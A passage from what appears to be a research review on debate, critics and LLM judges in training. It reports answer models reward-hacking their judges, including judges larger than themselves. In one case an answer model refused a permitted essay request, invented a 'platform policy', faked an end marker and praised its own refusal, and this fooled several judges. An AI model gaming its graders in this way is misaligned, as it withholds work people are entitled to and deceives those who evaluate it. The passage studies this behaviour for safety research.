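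Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but not on Lean proofs, where the judge accepted more of the selected proofs while fewer of them were correct. This suggests that rebuttals led the judge to drop valid objections. This may be because disputes about Lean are often about whether a theorem exists in the software library or whether a command does what the proof needs, and the judge can't run the proof, whereas it can check a disputed square in a puzzle against the examples. The instruction to the answer model never to concede may also have contributed.

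The researchers also tested whether debate helped only because it used more computation. They gave the answer model as much extra room to think as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

In one example, a selected critique led the judge to the correct verdict with a faulty counterexample. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 but said the formula matched this case by accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the true average was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one move and reaching the other takes four more on average.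 The program and the stronger critique were therefore both wrong.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that it was essential to train the critic along with the answer model. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model would have written anyway, whereas a model in training can change its answers to suit a fixed critic, and a trick that works on one question can spread to all the others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such universal tricks. A fixed critic might therefore choose well enough among 50 ordinary answers but fail after many training steps. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and Kenton and colleagues gave little detail about their fixed-critic runs.

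The null result on selecting critiques is also only weak evidence that selection has no benefit. The main experiments used 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved each in at most 60% of its attempts. Stronger selection makes the result depend more on a few extreme critiques, so a small effect is hard to detect. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped because it found critiques with better counterexamples. It hurt on one because even the best critiques contained no working counterexample.

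In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added almost nothing except on programs with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging a noisy judge's independent scores of the same answer, which does not require an opponent trying to win.

### Judges with and without reasoning

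A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests such as writing an essay, which have no answer key. They used 0-to-9 scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. They then trained three answer models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to get high scores from the smaller judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

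The judges without reasoning had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the answer models hacked all of them. The answer models' scores from the training judge approached 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. The 14B judge was larger than any of the answer models, so a model can hack a judge larger than itself.

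The reasoning judges, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters, appeared to do much better. With them, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive both judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a marker to suggest that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned essays about habits. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern.

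The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning about this specific pattern to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not stop the trick.

A judge's agreement with the standard before training did not predict these results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 0.86. The results depended on whether the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason without having seen it, the answer models hacked those judges in the usual way, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. One plausible interpretation is that the judges trained on the larger model's reasoning also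 inherited its blind spots, so training against them produced answers that fooled the larger model too.

This is a problem for studying debate on open-ended tasks with a stronger model in place of an answer key, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. By that measure, the essay refusals would count as a success. The mathematics experiments avoid the problem because final answers can be checked against a key.

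### The gap or the quality of the judge

The hacking of judges larger than the answer models raises the question of whether the gap between the two matters at all. Wang tested this with 12 combinations of judge and answer model on GSM8K. The answer models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion and gave a verdict without reasoning. Wang measured the depth of hacking by how many of the wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected it had come to accept:

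depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

Here f₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and f is the share it accepts later. A judge that goes from accepting 22% of wrong answers to 54% has a depth of about 0.41.

If the gap determines how fast hacking happens, a judge with a larger lead over the answer model should take longer to hack. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and in both, the judge with the larger lead was hacked sooner. The table shows one of them. A judge's skill is the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The last two columns give the average number of training steps before the depth reached 0.5, and the depth late in training.

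| Answer model | Solves | Judge | Judge's skill | Steps to 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge had the larger lead over its answer model in both size and skill, but its answer model hacked it 3.5 times sooner than a stronger answer model hacked the better judge. Across all 12 combinations, the depth of hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with the gap between judge and answer model. Twelve combinations are too few to establish statistically that skill matters more. Skill also did not fully explain the depth of hacking, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same answer model.

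Hacking did not always lower accuracy. With the 7B judge, accuracy stayed flat while the judge accepted more answers, but with a 1B judge, the 0.5B model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training with an answer key instead of the judge raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, so the judge was responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve with the key either.

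In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the answer model, so these results provide little evidence about weaker judges. The exception was a 0.6B judge that solved the problems about as well as its 1.5B answer model. Wang found no sign that the difference in size sped up hacking. But the answer model fooled both this judge and the comparison judge almost completely, so there was little room for a difference in how thoroughly they were fooled.

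A poor judge can also slow learning without the model exploiting the judge's errors. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a critic that habitually accepted false health claims, and it lost the habit more slowly when the judge penalised the habit less reliably. However, the choice of judge made little difference when both debaters were being trained.

Kenton and colleagues found that their weakened judge failed sooner than the original. This is consistent with either explanation, because they kept the answer model the same, so weakening the judge also widened the gap between the two. Separating the explanations would require training a weaker and a stronger answer model against the same judge, on problems where both can still improve and the judge is weaker than each of them.
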